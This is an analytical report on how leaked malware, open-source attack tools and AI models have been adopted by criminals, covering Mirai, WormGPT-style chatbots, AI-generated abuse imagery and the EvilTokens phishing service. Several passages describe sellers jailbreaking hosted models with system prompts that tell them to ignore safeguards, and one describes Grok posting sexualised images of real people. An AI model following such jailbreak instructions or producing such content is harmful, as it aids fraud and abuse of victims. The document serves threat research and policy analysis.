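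The study counted botnets and targets but not victims or losses, which is an important limitation. Even with a stable number of botnets, each one could have infected more computers or stolen more from each account. Some attackers may also have moved to versions that the files didn't capture. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes a private version, first identified five months after the leak, that no longer depended on central servers for instructions.

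The leak did produce new malware. Dell SecureWorks, a security company, reported that banking malware called IceIX was probably based on the leaked code, but said its development had "not been particularly robust". Many other variants also appeared. The number of targets hardly changed, however, so counting variants would have exaggerated the leak's effect.

The release of Mirai's source code at the end of September 2016 had a much more obvious effect. Mirai took over internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers by trying default passwords, then used them to flood websites with traffic and knock them offline. Its author published the code under the name "Anna-senpai". According to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016), he hoped that other people's botnets would help to hide his own. Like the makers of backdoored phishing kits, he hoped to benefit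 from strangers using his code.

Less than three weeks later, Softpedia reported that copycats had more than doubled the size of the original botnet. Infections peaked at 600,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. In late November one variant, which could also exploit a flaw in home routers, caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom. Many of the people involved were inexperienced. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* describes how such hackers made small changes to the code, built botnets with it and sometimes rented them out. The seven variants in the title, which their creator posted in 2018, barely differed from the original.

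Mirai is the best evidence for the speed claim among conventional tools. Its growth came quickly, and the shared code ties that growth to the release much more firmly than a date could. But Mirai already had several variants before its code became public, and code for similar botnets was already available for free. *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath* (Joven, 2018) lists four earlier leaks of code for attacking connected devices, one in 2008, one in 2012 and two in 2014. Anyone who wanted to build such a botnet in the summer of 2016 could have started from one of those. The marginal effect of releasing Mirai therefore depended on how much better its code was than theirs. The difference may have been large, since Mirai was evidently very effective.

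Joven also gives yearly counts of malware for connected devices, with Mirai's approximate share of each:

| Year | All malware counted | Mirai's share | Mirai | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13,281 | 3% | about 400 | about 12,900 |
| 2017 | 33,918 | 49% | about 16,600 | about 17,300 |
| 2018 | 80,853 | 31% | about 25,100 | about 55,800 |

Mirai accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase in variants in 2017, but more than four-fifths of the increase in 2018 came from other malware. Some of that malware may have borrowed from Mirai without being classed as Mirai, but the increase could also reflect a growing supply of badly protected devices, which would have attracted criminals anyway. Variant counts are also a poor measure of damage, because even a beginner's trivial change to the code counts as a new variant. Mirai infections had fallen to about 100,000 by February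 2017, although the code was still freely available.

The two leaks probably had different effects because Mirai's code did more of the criminal's work than Zeus's did. Mirai automatically found devices with default passwords, and whoever ran it could use the resulting botnet or rent it out straight away. Criminals could use Zeus to collect bank logins, but they still had to get the money out, which was the hard part.

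### How many public tools do attackers adopt?

People remember Zeus and Mirai because they were important, so these two cases are a poor guide to what usually happens when a tool becomes public. A better approach is to start with a list of published tools and find out which ones attackers adopted. Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer did this in 2020 for open-source "offensive security tools", which range from demonstrations of a single technique to complete programs for controlling a hacked computer.

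Many of these tools are small pieces of code that programmers build into larger programs, so they don't appear by name in reports of attacks. Litvak wrote software to work out the patterns each one would leave in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) says he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

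A broad range of groups used the tools, from the gang behind TrickBot to DarkHotel, which ZDNet describes as a nation-state group. The most popular tools were programs for controlling a computer remotely and code for running malware inside another program's memory. Litvak also saw big differences in skill. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the tools to their needs, and the best groups built them into their own software.

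Other counts suggest that attackers rely heavily on tools they didn't write. In 2020 the company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control malware from at least 80 families. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, open-source and commercially available tools dominated the most common families.

None of this shows how many attacks would have happened without the tools. Turla, a group that Litvak studied, had used the free tool Metasploit for two years to get into its targets. It did so partly for anonymity, since anybody might be using Metasploit and a failed attack wouldn't reveal who was behind it. Turla had its own software, so Metasploit helped it hide its identity more than it expanded what the group could do.

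Ordinary criminals probably gain more from public code than government groups do. Litvak, quoted in The Daily Swig, explains that they have fewer resources and so have a strong motive to use it instead of writing their own. Hughes and colleagues argue that the cybercrime underground has hardly any capacity for basic research. They say new kinds of attack come mostly from academics, security companies and governments, and that criminals are good at using other people's inventions. If that is right, publication in general matters a good deal to what criminals can do in the long run, but any particular release may not matter much because they have so many to choose from. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* lists leaked source code, demonstrations of new flaws, blogs and hacking forums among criminals' sources.

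### The argument over publishing attack tools

Security researchers have argued for years about whether to publish tools like these. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarises both positions. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and spare them from developing their own. Supporters reply that the tools teach defenders how attacks work, keep penetration testers up to date and help train newcomers to an understaffed profession. When Litvak wrote, there was very little evidence for either view.

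Research on session theft gives the supporters a good example. Kondracki and colleagues could build their detector because they were able to download the tools, run them on 30 servers around the world and record how they behaved. They gave the security company Palo Alto Networks their list of 1,220 sites, 42.4% of which were missing from its phishing database, and the company began to adopt the detector. Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published code that helps websites block Modlishka and Evilginx, though it warned that a determined attacker could get around the code.

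Malware that contains public code is also easier for defenders to find than malware written from scratch, because the public code leaves recognisable traces. Intezer told The Daily Swig that it had found almost undetected tools from the hacking group Lazarus by searching for one open-source component.

A critic could object that defenders would not need to detect Evilginx if nobody had released it. This objection is fair if criminals would otherwise have lacked the method, but much weaker if they already had it in 2017, as Malwarebytes suggests. In that case, the published tools let researchers study an attack that would have happened anyway. The benefits are also easy to overstate, because detection only helps when somebody acts on it. More than half of the domains that Kondracki and colleagues found were on none of the blocklists they checked. The lists that did include a domain took a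 week on average to add it, compared with about nine hours for ordinary phishing sites.

Litvak himself was undecided. He told The Daily Swig that there was no hard data on the benefits, and he was most doubtful about large programs that contain everything an intruder needs. According to ZDNet, he advised researchers who publish tools to make them harder to use or, failing that, to put odd values in the code that defenders could search for. Mimikatz is a tool that attackers commonly use to move from one computer to others on the same network, and its author had included such a value as an unusual default setting. Making a tool harder to use will also put off some of the defenders and students for whom the author published it.

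### What the widely adopted tools had in common

The advice to make tools harder to use rests on one of Litvak's clearest findings, that attackers rarely used public tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even when the tools were obviously powerful. Session-stealing software seems to follow the same pattern. Kondracki and colleagues judged Evilginx the easiest of the three free tools to operate, because it automates most of the setup, and they credit its features for a surge in its popularity among attackers. Modlishka can imitate only one site at a time and leaves more of the work to the user. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, as they did not publish a separate count of sites for each tool.

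Completeness also helped tools spread. Litvak thought remote-control programs were popular because they contained all the features needed for an intrusion. Mirai's code included the malware, the program for loading it onto devices, and the server for controlling them once infected. But the popular components for hiding in another program's memory did only one small job. They were a ready-made solution to a common problem, and criminals could add them to existing malware without redesigning it.

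To spread, a free tool also had to be better than what criminals already had. The other group of tools that attackers mostly ignored was software for stealing saved passwords and other credentials. Demand for such software was high, but Litvak believed that criminals preferred the products sold on underground forums, which had more features than the tools researchers published.

Whether a tool was free seems to have mattered less than these other factors. The two tools Recorded Future found most often on attackers' servers in 2020 were Metasploit, which is open source, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial product whose developer had never released the code.

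## What has been built for crime on open-weight models?

WormGPT, the first criminal chatbot to become widely known, went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground forum. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI had released openly in 2021. WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data about malware. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, repeats this claim without confirming it. Subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

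WormGPT seems to fit the predicted path from open release to criminal product only partly. GPT-J had been free to download for over a year when WormGPT's creator started work in February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Simonovich traces criminals' interest in language models to ChatGPT, which frustrated them by refusing to write malicious material. The demand therefore seems to have come from a hosted model, though GPT-J gave the creator something to build on.

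WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day the reporter Brian Krebs identified its creator. It already had imitators. Sellers of the best known, FraudGPT, offered phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials. Researchers who paid for FraudGPT that year never received access, so they couldn't find out which model it used.

### An early study of 212 products

In *Malla*, the first systematic study of the market, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings dated from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums, and found 14 services for sale. They also collected 198 free "projects" from Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where anyone can set up a chatbot on an existing model. A project counted as malicious if it produced usable malicious code, a readable phishing email or a working phishing page at least once in three attempts.

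The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. Two of these, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were only jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get an existing model past its safeguards. For four of the other seven, the source code, network traffic or hosting page revealed the model. The evidence for the remaining three was suggestive but inconclusive, so the researchers trained a program to recognise models by their answers. They put 20 malicious prompts to six candidate models repeatedly and collected 15,114 responses. The program identified the right model with a precision and recall of 0.87. It could only choose among the six candidates, but its results matched the sellers' claims and what the traffic suggested.

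Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's hosted models, three on GPT-3.5 and three on older models called Davinci. Only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model, an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download. Hosted models were even more common among the free projects: 174 used GPT-3.5, 16 used Anthropic's Claude and six used GPT-4. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model.

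The projects are poor evidence of what criminals prefer, because anything set up on Poe or FlowGPT had to use a model the site offered. The sample also excluded anyone who ran a model at home. The seven services are a much smaller group, but their sellers could choose any model, and nearly all chose OpenAI's.

Lin and colleagues call a model "uncensored" if it answers without filtering, and they include the Davinci models, whose weights OpenAI never released. Their finding that sellers often used uncensored models therefore doesn't show that sellers often used altered open weights. Four of the seven services used a model the researchers called uncensored, and three of those four stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January 2024. FreedomGPT was still available that March, but so was XXXGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

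Sellers may have preferred OpenAI's models because they were better. EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, which both used OpenAI models, produced code that compiled about two-thirds of the time. FreedomGPT's code compiled 21% of the time, and none of its phishing pages worked. A service's set-up also mattered a lot, since XXXGPT used the same model as EscapeGPT but its code compiled only 5% of the time. But when the researchers tested the models directly, both Davinci models did better than Pygmalion and the altered Llama 2.

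None of the products was very impressive. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two specific software flaws, and none of the 22 that compiled worked. They also showed phishing emails to 83 people, who recognised 78% of those written by the criminal products but only 69% of those written by people before GPT-3.5 came out. The more expensive products weren't always better. BadGPT cost $120 a month and produced little of use, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so these results describe the early market, not what a criminal could get from a model now.

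WormGPT's revenue is the best evidence that people paid for criminal AI tools. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is about twice as much per month as the known revenue of the phishing service RaccoonO365, though WormGPT earned it for less than two months. Some of the money may have come from defrauding buyers. Payments continued for five weeks after WormGPT's announced closure, and the researchers and several people who complained on forums paid and received nothing. The number of payments also doesn't show how many people subscribed, because the 57 payments to one of the addresses averaged $27, well below the price of a month's access.

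### One brand name, several models

Other sellers kept using the WormGPT name. Simonovich tested two chatbots advertised under that name on another underground forum, BreachForums, in October 2024 and February 2025. Each revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a seller adds to every conversation. The later chatbot, sold by keanu, identified its model as Grok, a hosted model from xAI. The seller had instructed Grok to ignore its safeguards.

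The earlier chatbot, from a seller called xzin0vich, used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Its instructions named Mixtral, and the technical details it gave matched that model. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned it on criminal material, but offers no direct evidence. If the instructions were enough to make Mixtral comply, the seller may not have altered the weights.

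Simonovich told The Record, in *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, that xAI could in theory recognise the seller's instructions and cut off access, though he expected the seller to keep trying to evade detection. Mistral cannot cut off a seller who runs Mixtral on private hardware.

WormGPT 4, which sellers began promoting in September 2025, is harder to classify because its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained or fine-tuned a model. It cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Unit 42 found that it readily wrote ransomware code and a ransom note. But in CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*, Andy Piazza, Unit 42's head of threat intelligence, said that most malware written by language models was easy to detect in internal tests. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571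 subscribers, which Unit 42 took as evidence of a dedicated user base. As with RaccoonO365, the number of paying customers may be much smaller.

KawaiiGPT is a free program that appeared in July 2025. Its creator said it was a custom model and reported over 500 registered users. CyberScoop thought it was probably a copy of an open-source or older commercial model. Unit 42 set it up in less than five minutes, and the creator mentioned running costs and work involving Grok and Claude in an update. The quick setup and the update suggest but don't prove that the program sends its requests to hosted models.

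Sellers have good reason to claim that a model is their own, because criminals want privacy and a product that depends on Google or OpenAI could stop working at any time. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the seller of Xanthorox claimed to run it on dedicated servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it actually used commercial models, including Google's Gemini. Xanthorox also contained four open-source programs, but these were ordinary software for connecting and operating models, so they don't make it an example of misused open weights.

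Kriminal.ai made much the same claim in 2026, describing itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets other software use a hosted model). But SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatDown found Grok named as the main model in the service's code. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok 4. The code listed Claude as well, but nothing else confirmed that the service used it. For specialist tasks, Kriminal.ai used two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, but these were also hosted models, which it reached through a company called OpenRouter.

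Kriminal.ai displayed figures of more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. These figures are unverified and, even if accurate, come to only about eight messages per user. The most expensive plan, at $99 a month, allowed about 1,800 messages, so ten or eleven customers using their full allowance could have sent all 18,400 in a month.

### Which models the products use

By 2026, a product's brand name was almost no guide to the software behind it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that current versions of WormGPT shared no code with the original and were often simple wrappers around Grok or Mixtral. FraudGPT had also become a wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Rapid7 also described GhostGPT, a Telegram chatbot with few independently confirmed abilities, and BruteForceAI, which uses language models to attack login pages, but did not name the model behind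 either.

The table sorts the named products by the model underneath. It leaves out phishing services that have added AI features, such as EvilTokens.

| Type | Product | Model underneath | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned open weights | WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Published reports; the fine-tuning is the creator's claim |
| Fine-tuned open weights | FreedomGPT (2023) | Altered Llama 2 | Product's own files and analysis of its answers |
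| Open weights, fine-tuning unconfirmed | xzin0vich's WormGPT (2024) | Mixtral | Leaked instructions and the chatbot's answers |
| Wrapper on a hosted model | BadGPT, EscapeGPT, XXXGPT (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, analysis of answers, hosting page |
| Wrapper on a hosted model | DarkGPT, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT (2023) | Davinci | Source code or analysis of answers |
| Wrapper on a hosted model | keanu's WormGPT (2025) | Grok | Leaked instructions and the chatbot's answers |
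| Wrapper on a hosted model | Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial models | Google's investigation |
| Wrapper on hosted models | Kriminal.ai (2026) | Mainly Grok, with Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large | Code and the chatbot's answers |
| Wrapper on a hosted model | FraudGPT (2026 versions) | Jailbroken commercial models | Rapid7's survey; the 2023 model is unknown |
| Jailbreak prompt only | CodeGPT, MakerGPT (2023) | None of their own | Samples of the product |
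| Unknown | BLACKHATGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT (2023), WormGPT 4, KawaiiGPT (2025), GhostGPT, BruteForceAI | Not established | Sellers' claims or none |

Most of the criminal chatbots that researchers have analyzed used something other than open-source models. Of the 22 products, three appear to have run mainly on open weights, while ten were wrappers around hosted models. CyberScoop, however, describes products sold as WormGPT as usually "cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets".

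But the count probably understates criminals' use of open weights. Researchers find products by looking for advertisements, and AI companies find misuse by watching their own customers. A gang that runs an altered model on its own computer doesn't need to advertise it, and no AI company can see what the gang does. Anyone who knows how to use such a model also has little reason to pay €100 a month for WormGPT. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

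A criminal with a stolen account can use a leading hosted model without buying a criminal product or running an open-weight model. Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen access to ordinary AI services were often still the default at the bottom of the market. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in stolen API keys, which give software access to a hosted model at the victim's expense.

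### Advertising and fraud on buyers

Some criminal AI products never worked. Lin and colleagues paid for access to WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. Forum users reported scams involving WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. In total, five of the 14 services in the study failed to deliver to the researchers or were reported as scams. The true share could be higher, since people who lose money on an illegal purchase can't go to the police.

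Rapid7 was still warning in 2026 about "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram. It thought many sellers renamed products to avoid a shutdown or to recover their reputation after a product failed. Neither Rapid7 nor Lin and colleagues estimated what share of the market was fraudulent. But counts of advertisements exaggerate how much has been built, because a seller who rebrands the same wrapper four times is counted as having four new products.

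Criminals pay for AI packaged by others, which partly supports the packaging claim. But the sellers have mostly packaged paid access to commercial models, and few depend on anything a developer released openly. The sellers add a jailbreak, accept cryptocurrency, and save the customer from opening an account with an AI company.

### Image models and child sexual abuse

The record for images is very different, and it gives the strongest support for the speed claim. Before 2022, people who wanted to make fake sexual images mostly used face-swapping tools. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) says the release of open-source image generators in 2021 and 2022 was a "significant step-change" because it let people without technical expertise misuse the technology too.

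Misuse followed quickly. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs Europe's largest hotline for finding and removing child sexual abuse material, first saw AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). In its first study, published that October, the foundation found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The technology came mostly from open-source models, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

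Offenders often alter the models before using them. Casper and colleagues, citing the foundation's research and a study by Hawkins and colleagues, say modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Much of this modification uses small add-ons that fine-tune a general image generator to depict a particular person. The foundation says people with little skill or money can make one from a small set of photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

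Some offenders have trained these add-ons on pictures of known victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* describes one, free for anyone to download, that generates new images of a survivor of child sexual abuse. No comparable add-on has become a standard tool among fraudsters, although the method also works on text models.

Offenders also discuss new models as they come out. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) quotes a forum discussion in which one user was surprised at how uncensored a model was and looked forward to what fine-tuning would make possible. The foundation didn't name the model, but such fine-tuning usually requires open weights. This is a much more direct link between a release and its misuse than anyone has found for criminal chatbots.

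Videos provide a second test. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found nine deepfake videos on a dark-web forum in spring 2024, having found none in October 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Grim Report Discovers First AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse Videos*. Many appeared to have been made with free, open-source software. The foundation recorded 13 AI-generated abuse videos in all of 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. Companies were already selling access to hosted video generators in 2024, so the timing fits open release better than the arrival of AI video in general.

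The size of the increase is less certain, because the foundation's totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, to 4,586. Perhaps offenders switched to video, or perhaps analysts spent more of their time looking for it.

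The number of AI-generated still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (its earlier count for 2025 was slightly higher). These figures exclude videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be nearly three times that of 2025. AI-generated material made up about 1% of the abuse images recorded in 2025, according to the foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

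"Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, are the closest image-based equivalent to an AI misuse kit, because the customer uploads a picture and never has to handle a model. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports to a confidential helpline about sexual images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may not have been made with AI. The figures also don't identify the models used, so they can't show how far these services depend on open weights.

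### Why images spread more than crime chatbots

Both kinds of offender had free models available. There are thousands of altered text models, yet most of the criminal chatbots that researchers have examined don't use them. The difference must therefore come from the crimes themselves, since open weights were not in short supply.

An abuse image is harmful as soon as it exists, and many offenders want the image for themselves. Its maker can complete the offence with an image model alone, without a fake website, list of targets or way to launder money. A text model, by contrast, helps with only one stage of a fraud.

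Image offenders also have more reason than fraudsters to avoid hosted models. A request for a sexual image of a child is plainly illegal, and so is the resulting image, which makes both easier for a company to recognise. Fraud is much easier to hide, because a message asking a colleague to pay an invoice looks the same whether or not the invoice is real. Requests for malicious code can also look innocent. Google found malware that sent prompts to Gemini while running to generate parts of its code, and those prompts would probably not have seemed malicious on their own. A fraudster gains little from switching to a weaker open model if a hosted one will produce what they need.

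A capable image generator can run on a home computer with a good graphics card, whereas the strongest open-weight language models need far more expensive equipment. An offender can therefore generate images in private and at little cost. The foundation says that single applications now do what used to take several tools, which removes much of the remaining technical work.

### The Grok images of early 2026

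A hosted model can cause the same kind of harm if its safeguards are weak enough. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, and it posted sexualised versions in public replies. xAI had not released the image model's weights, but users only had to type a request under somebody else's photograph. Grok was easier to use for this kind of image than any open-weight model, and the results immediately reached a large audience.

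The episode weakens any argument that open weights are the only route to mass-produced sexual images. It also makes the foundation's figures for 2026 harder to interpret, because they don't separate images made with open models from those made with hosted ones. But xAI could change the service for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. After protests from governments and the public, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

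## Do AI-equipped phishing services depend on open models?

Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT wrote text for their customers, who still had to carry out the crime. EvilTokens, a phishing service that opened in February 2026, built language models into the phishing operation itself. Customers used it to break into Microsoft 365 email accounts, and the models then searched the stolen mail for payments to divert. Investigators linked the service to more than 12,000 mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Two of the models were open-weight, so EvilTokens is a good case for asking whether such a service needs open models.

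### From a login code to a payment fraud

EvilTokens relied on device-code phishing, which abuses a login method meant for devices such as smart TVs and printers. Normally the device shows a short code, which its owner enters in a browser on a phone or computer to log the device in. In the fraud, the criminal requests the code and sends it to the victim in a convincing email. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real website and unknowingly logs the criminal in. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) explains that the criminal never needs the password and that the access can survive a password change. The result is much like that of a session-stealing kit, but the criminal doesn't have to relay the login.

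Device-code phishing does not require a language model. ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, says researchers had found at least 11 kits offering the technique by April 2026, including EvilTokens. Microsoft found that a campaign that matched EvilTokens succeeded more often than earlier device-code attacks. Microsoft attributed this to automation, which among other things got around the short life of the login codes.

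The phishing emails covered 44 themes, such as invoices and shared files, and an AI assistant helped customers tailor them to a target. But the most distinctive use of AI came after the break-in. To commit business email compromise, a criminal has to find out who pays whom, how much and when. Microsoft told reporters that criminals used to spend days or weeks reading a stolen mailbox to learn this, and that EvilTokens did most of that work within minutes. Customers could use ready-made prompts to find discussions of bank transfers or the best person to impersonate.

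### Llama for the fraud, GPT-4o-mini for translation

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes three models working in sequence. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, read up to 5,000 of a victim's emails and picked out account numbers, amounts, deadlines and who reported to whom. The larger Llama 3.3 70B combined these details, scored the mailbox's potential for fraud and drafted emails in the victim's style. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, translated stolen mail for customers who didn't speak English.

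The sellers accessed both Llama models through Groq instead of running them on their own computers. Groq is an American company that hosts open-weight models and is unrelated to xAI's Grok. It could therefore monitor the requests and close the account, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o-mini. Check Point Research doesn't mention any fine-tuning. The sellers built a way to avoid refusals into the product, so customers never saw it and needed no knowledge of AI.

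Much of the public information about the models comes from *EvilTokens* (2026), an analysis by the security company Sekoia. Cisco's security research group, Talos, summarises the same findings. But Devendorf's *EvilTokens* (2026) reported a Llama model summarising stolen mail four days before Sekoia published its findings on the models. The evidence that EvilTokens used Llama therefore comes from more than one report.

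The evidence that the service used Llama comes from what researchers saw in the spring. The sellers kept adding AI features after that and could have replaced Llama by September, when Microsoft said only that the service used several AI models and that OpenAI had been an important partner in the takedown. Microsoft declined to name the other AI platforms.

Check Point Research thinks the sellers deliberately matched each job to a model. The small Llama was cheap enough for bulk reading. GPT-4o-mini was good at languages, and a translation request would look harmless to OpenAI. The sellers sent the incriminating work to Groq because, on this account, OpenAI monitors its customers more closely. This is plausible, but Check Point inferred it from the service's design, and the sellers are not known to have said so.

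They may have given the choice much less thought, since AI wrote a good deal of the platform. Greig reports that investigators found it largely "vibe coded", meaning that language models wrote most of the software. Kapko more cautiously refers to "portions" of the platform, while Check Point Research reports high confidence that AI generated the part running on the sellers' servers. A coding assistant asked to add a fast, cheap model might well have suggested Llama on Groq. None of these accounts identifies the model that wrote the code. If it was closed, EvilTokens depended on closed models for writing its code as well as for translation.

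### What customers paid

Kapko and Greig both give the price as $1,500 to join and $500 a month. But Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’*, quotes an investigator at Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that traced the payments, who put the price at $100 to $300 a month.

Coinbase's own figures fit the higher price better. It found more than 1,000 payments from over 700 cryptocurrency addresses, totaling about $1.1 million. The average payment was around $1,100, far too much for a subscription of $100 to $300 unless most customers paid for many months in advance. At the higher price, 600 joining fees and 400 monthly payments would come to $1.1 million.

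The lower price may have applied to an add-on or an earlier product. The sellers offered some tools separately, including a $500 program for browsing victims' accounts. The traced payments began in October 2025, four months before EvilTokens opened.

The payments come to roughly $120,000 a month, about 17 times RaccoonO365's known revenue. EvilTokens had more customers, about 1,000 by Microsoft's count, but the known totals work out at only 12 mailboxes broken into per customer, compared with 25 to 50 stolen logins per estimated RaccoonO365 subscription. EvilTokens customers also paid more per account, about $90 compared with $20.

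These comparisons are rough because the figures for both services are incomplete, and Coinbase's total for EvilTokens stops in June, three months before the takedown. But they suggest that customers were willing to pay a lot for something other than the number of accounts they could open. That may have been the AI's search of the mailbox, or access that lasted longer than a stolen password would.

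How much customers stole is much harder to estimate. Microsoft matched EvilTokens to 13 complaints to the FBI, with reported losses of about $1.7 million, or $130,000 each on average. Microsoft considers the total conservative because many victims don't report fraud and investigators can't link every loss to a particular service. The documented losses are about one and a half times what customers paid the sellers. That would be a modest return on a serious crime, so the true losses were probably much higher. The average would still be a poor guide to what a typical customer stole, because a few large frauds could account for most of the money.

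### What rose by 1,380%?

CyberScoop's *This phishing kit looks more like BEC-as-a-service* reports that EvilTokens' attacks rose by 1,380% between early 2025 and early 2026. This can't be right, because the service did not exist in early 2025.

The figure is Huntress's measure of the rise in all device-code phishing, so it includes attacks made with other kits. According to Expert Insights' *Huntress Reports 1,380% Surge in AI-Powered Device Code Phishing* (2026) and Axios, it compares the first four months of 2026 with the last six of 2025, so it also includes attacks in January, before EvilTokens opened. If Huntress compared total attacks in each period, the monthly rate rose even more, about 22-fold, because the later period was shorter. ThaiCERT's notice gives a 37-fold rise for 2026. Such figures depend heavily on the source and its choice of baseline months.

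EvilTokens probably contributed a good deal to the increase. Microsoft described it as a key driver of large-scale device-code phishing, and Huntress linked it to the surge. In one wave of attacks on 344 organisations, Huntress found that no two messages were identical. Expert Insights attributes this to AI-generated emails, but software can also make each message unique without a language model. Cisco Talos recovered two emails from a related operation that were almost identical but contained different short strings of random characters.

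### The lawsuit and arrests

Microsoft sued in a US federal court together with Health-ISAC, a non-profit that works on cybersecurity in the health sector. Under a court order of 15 September, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 domains (150 according to Greig) that supported EvilTokens. Three days later, London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering. Roberts dates the arrests to 11 September, but the date used here is Kapko's, which matches what the police told Greig. The police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft's legal filings also refer to five unidentified people who allegedly supported or used the service.

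The investigators concentrated on websites, payments and people. They had help from OpenAI and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Neither Kapko nor Greig mentions Groq among the partners, but Greig says dozens of companies took part, so the omission may mean nothing.

Sekoia published its findings in April, so the companies hosting the models had five months' public warning by September. Check Point Research says the sellers responded to the findings by developing AI features faster. Groq and OpenAI may have closed the sellers' accounts during that time, but if they did, that didn't stop the service.

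### If Meta had never released Llama

Open weights probably gave EvilTokens' sellers a wider choice of hosts. OpenAI decides which companies may offer GPT-4o-mini, whereas any company with suitable computers can host Llama, so the sellers could look for a host that was cheap or did little to vet its customers. A company that only hosts other developers' models may also have less experience in recognising misuse than the developers do, though no one has compared Groq's monitoring with OpenAI's.

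If every host had refused to serve them, the sellers could have run Llama themselves. The 8B model fits on an ordinary home computer, and a business that had taken in $1.1 million could afford the more powerful machines needed for the 70B model. Check Point Research found forum users recommending private copies to avoid monitoring.

Price seems the weakest part of the case for Llama's importance, because the sellers could easily have paid for a closed model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 at 15 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 500 tokens an email, reading a mailbox of 5,000 emails would cost about 38 cents. A customer with 12 stolen mailboxes would have added less than $5 to the sellers' costs, against a fee of $500 a month. Drafting the fraudulent emails would cost more per token, but there were far fewer of them.

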